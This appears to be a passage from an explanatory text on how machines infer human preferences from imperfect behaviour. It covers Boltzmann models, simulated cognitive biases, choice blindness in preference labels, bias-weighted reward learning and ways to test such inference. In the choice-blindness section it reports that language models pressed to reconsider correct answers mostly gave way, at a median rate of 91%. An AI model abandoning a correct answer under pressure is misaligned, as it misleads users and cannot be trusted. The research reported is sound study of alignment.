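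| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policy unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Always optimal | Essentially none | Essentially none |

Suppose someone values three meals at 2, 1 and 0. From habit, they order the best meal 60% of the time, the middle one 10% and the worst one 30%. A machine that uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 infers that, compared with the middle meal, the best is worth 1.79 more and the worst is worth 1.10 more. It will serve the best meal when it is available, but if the kitchen runs out of that meal, it will serve the worst one instead of the middle one.

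With unlimited data, which these theorems assume, a wrong β only stretches or shrinks the rewards a machine infers. This is consistent with the odds of 22,000 to 1 in the earlier example, where both machines favoured A. The danger is that a machine with a wrong β will act too soon, on a small amount of data.

### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Biases do not always make goals harder to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with many different biases and tested what a machine could infer from each. They used simulations because researchers cannot assign biases to real people or observe their reward functions to check the answer.

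They built each bias by changing one part of the calculation a perfect planner would make:

| Part of the calculation | Bias that results |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Random mistakes, as in the Boltzmann rule |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
| Size of rewards | Losses loom larger than gains, and large amounts feel less different |
| Adding up rewards | Only the most intense moment counts |
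| Weight on the future | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

In 20 small random worlds, the machine had to identify one reward function out of 64. When it knew the person's bias exactly and saw 30 steps, every kind of bias except the distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which the machine made better inferences than it did from perfect planning. The researchers picked the best strength for each bias, and extreme strengths often made inference worse.

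A bias such as short-sightedness can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In one example, a small prize is near a walker, and a larger one lies beyond a hole in the ice. A walker who plans far ahead goes around the hole to the larger prize whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing, so a machine can't infer the small prize's value from the path. A walker who looks only five steps ahead goes to the small prize if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing, so a machine that knows how far ahead the walker looks can tell which value is correct.

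The same short-sightedness misleads a machine whose model of the walker leaves it out. Suppose the nearby prize is worth 1, and the machine must infer whether the distant one is worth 4 or 0. A walker who cannot see that far goes to the nearby prize in either case, so the correct posterior for each value stays at 0.5. A machine that uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, ignoring the effort of walking, assigns a probability of 0.94 to the distant prize being worth 0. It may then steer the walker away from a prize they would have wanted had they known it was within reach.

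Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated drivers who differed in how much they valued speed. The machine had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had, so its log loss was 1.39 before it had any driving data. The loss fell to 0.69 with data from drivers who planned three steps ahead. It stayed at 1.38 with data from drivers who planned seven steps ahead, because they all merged in much the same way. Among the drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed overtook by going off the road.

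When the machine instead assumed that biased people followed the Boltzmann rule, it often did worse than if it had kept its prior. The researchers set β to 10 for this comparison, which may have caused part of the harm, because with a β that high the machine treats almost every departure from the best action as informative. Fitting β would probably have reduced the harm in some cases, as it did with short-sighted people in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations.

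A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of the harm. A machine given the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule. So did a machine that modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person was actually planning only a few steps ahead. But the machine needs a quite precise model of a bias to benefit from it.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act in a biased way when they demonstrate a task for a robot. That would be hard to do reliably. If a person forgot the instruction halfway through, the robot's model of them would be wrong again.

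### People who defend choices they did not make

The models so far assume that the person at least has a preference when they choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) questions this assumption for the comparisons that developers use to train language models. The study adapts an older experiment on choice blindness, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, received the other photograph by sleight of hand, and usually explained why they had chosen that one.

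Wu recruited 50 people online. Each read 20 pairs of answers from an AI system and picked the better one in each pair. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, this page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side.

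The 50 participants objected in only 9% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of them missed all four swaps. One participant had picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in a different answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 9% figure probably understates how many people noticed something. Language models coded the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said they had not chosen the answer. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards. Some of the other justifications drew on the answer the person had actually chosen.

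The swaps came after people chose, so they did not corrupt the labels a developer would have collected. The experiment shows that people's explanations are poor evidence of why they chose as they did. It is weaker evidence about the choices themselves, because someone may have a real but slight preference between two short answers on an unfamiliar subject and soon forget which one they picked.

The problem persisted when language models replaced people. Wu told 15 models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When Wu instead named the right answer but pressed the models to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91% across the 13 models given this test in its proper form.

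To test how much unreliable labels matter, Wu trained reward models on comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed in the smaller of two networks, and 33% in the larger. Accuracy, the usual measure of how often the model scores the preferred answer higher, hardly changed at first. With 10% of labels reversed, it dropped by less than one percentage point in the smaller network.

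The Bradley–Terry rule explains much of this. Suppose people prefer answer x to y 90% of the time, a gap of 2.2 in the scores. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, x wins only 74% of the comparisons and the gap falls to 1.05, but x still ranks above y. Random reversals shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores but don't change its ranking unless they affect at least half of the labels.

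Errors are worse when they concentrate on pairs with small gaps. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People's judgments are also likely to be least stable on pairs with small gaps. In another test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. The more training labels Wu had reversed, the less the model's choices improved on random ones. Yet every model, even the one trained with half the labels reversed, gave its choices higher scores when it had more answers to pick from.

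The study did not measure how many labels are wrong in real training data. The 91% of swaps that passed without an objection does not estimate that number, because Wu imposed the reversals in the training experiments at rates chosen in advance. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests instability, but two people can also disagree because they want different things.

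### Lowering β where a bias is likely

If some choices are less trustworthy than others, a developer can give them a lower β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a way to do this for each comparison separately. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the person's choice reflects a bias. The developer then sets

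β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is the threshold at which doubt begins to count and k controls how sharply β falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that the judge considers 90% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.018, and one with a 10% chance of bias gets 0.982.

The judge assesses the person's answer as well as the question. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A person who avoids this mistake still gets a high β, even though the question often misleads others.

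Lowering β for everyone would not help, for the same reason it did not help with the smoker. If three people choose a wrong answer and one chooses the right answer, any single β above zero gives the wrong answer the higher score. With separate values of β, the three suspect choices might each count for 0.018 and the sound one for 0.982, so the right answer would score higher.

Horter and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset that covers about 30 biases. They simulated human labels that favored the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with separate values of β then chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Models trained with a fixed β chose it less than 2% of the time because they had learned to copy the majority.

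These gains depended almost entirely on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For biases it detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For biases it detected with below 55% accuracy, there was almost no gain. The researchers also needed some known answers, both to tune k and t and to correct the judge where it was systematically backwards, which took 20 labelled examples of each bias.

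Every question in these tests had a right answer, but questions about real preferences often don't. If someone chooses a cautious investment, a judge may call it loss aversion when the person cannot afford to lose the money. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and argue that their method corrects only biases that psychologists have long documented. That limits the risk, but a documented bias can still be the wrong explanation of a particular choice. Developers could reduce the harm by sending doubtful comparisons back to the people who made them, instead of quietly giving those comparisons less weight.

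### Whether there is a preference to recover

Choice blindness raises a deeper objection to all the methods so far, which are designed to recover a reward function that existed before the inference began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences when they have to choose, using reasons and values that may not fit on a single scale.

One example is a person deciding whether to stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or move to a secure one without political freedom. The person may prefer neither option but still not consider them equally good. A reward function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A reward function also has difficulty representing commitments that stretch over time. The value of keeping a promise depends on having made it, so the description of the present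 situation would have to include the promise.

A machine could look for such gaps by making one option slightly better. Suppose someone picks each of two jobs half the time. If the jobs are equally good and the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, then after a bonus worth 1 is added to one job, they will pick that job 73% of the time. If they still pick each job half the time, even though they would clearly like the bonus, then treating the jobs as equal was a mistake, and the machine should leave the choice to them.

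Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a richer forward model with three stages. The person first evaluates the options on separate standards, such as safety or fairness, then weighs these standards against one another where that is possible, and finally decides. A machine could in principle invert all three stages. But they expect that decisions alone may not reveal enough about what someone means by a standard like "helpful", and suggest that language models could supply some of this knowledge.

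Defenders of the simpler approach can reasonably reply that even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Someone who wants coffee carried across a desk can weigh speed against spills. Even if they worked out that trade-off only when the robot started moving, their preference is still worth acting on.

Defenders can also respond that people's mistakes have a structure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Such models give more weight to choices people have thought about for longer. They also exclude many of the strange planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so they may let us infer preferences that we couldn't identify by favoring simplicity alone. This approach still relies on an assumption about people, but psychologists can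 test that assumption.

These replies work less well for an assistant that helps with a person's whole life, because its questions may shape the person's answers. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people later favoured faces they had been misled into thinking they had chosen. In such cases, a confident posterior might describe a preference the assistant helped to create.

### Tests to run

A designer should first test whether the model predicts what people do in new situations. The best situations are those where the leading explanations predict different behavior, such as the heated pool for the swimmer. The designer fits the model without data from these situations, records its predictions before looking at that data, and calculates the log loss. If the loss is higher than it would be with equal probabilities for all the options, the model is overconfident or wrong about something important.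 A low loss is encouraging, but as the smoker shows, a model with the wrong goal may also predict correctly.

Simulated people can be used to test whether the machine infers the right goals, because the designer knows their true goals. Checking predictions of behavior can't test this. The simulation should include people with each plausible bias at several strengths, as well as people who have mistaken beliefs or fewer options than the machine assumes. The machine should interpret all of them with its normal model, and the designer should measure the log loss and the reward lost when the machine acts. If the loss rises gradually with the strength of the bias, a small mistake in the model is probably tolerable. If the machine does worse than its prior for some kind of person, it should ask questions or leave things alone when it may be dealing with such a person. Someone outside the project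 should also design a few of the simulated people, since the designer is unlikely to simulate a bias they have not thought of.

With real people, the machine can infer the goal separately from each type of signal and compare the results. Suppose it starts from an even prior and infers a probability of 0.95 that the person wants a careful delivery from comparisons alone, but 0.05 from demonstrations alone. The two signals contradict each other, so at least one of their forward models is probably wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods would hide this, because the resulting posterior of 0.5 looks like ordinary uncertainty. Agreement is more reassuring if the signals have different weaknesses. In Shaheen and colleagues' trial, the same misconceptions affected comparisons, corrections and uses of the off switch, so agreement among those three would not rule out a false belief.

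Finally, the person should judge the result. The machine can describe what it inferred and what it would do in a few concrete cases, some of them unfamiliar. Choice blindness shows that the machine shouldn't just present its conclusion and ask for approval. If people accept 95% of correct descriptions and 91% of false ones, their approval multiplies the odds that a description is correct by only 1.04. If they still accept 95% of correct descriptions but only 20% of false ones, it multiplies the odds by 4.75.

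Researchers can test how informative approval is by assigning people a known goal and showing them a mix of true and false descriptions of that goal. In actual use, the machine can show two competing descriptions in random order, without revealing which it ranks higher, and ask again on another day. The person should also be able to reject both.
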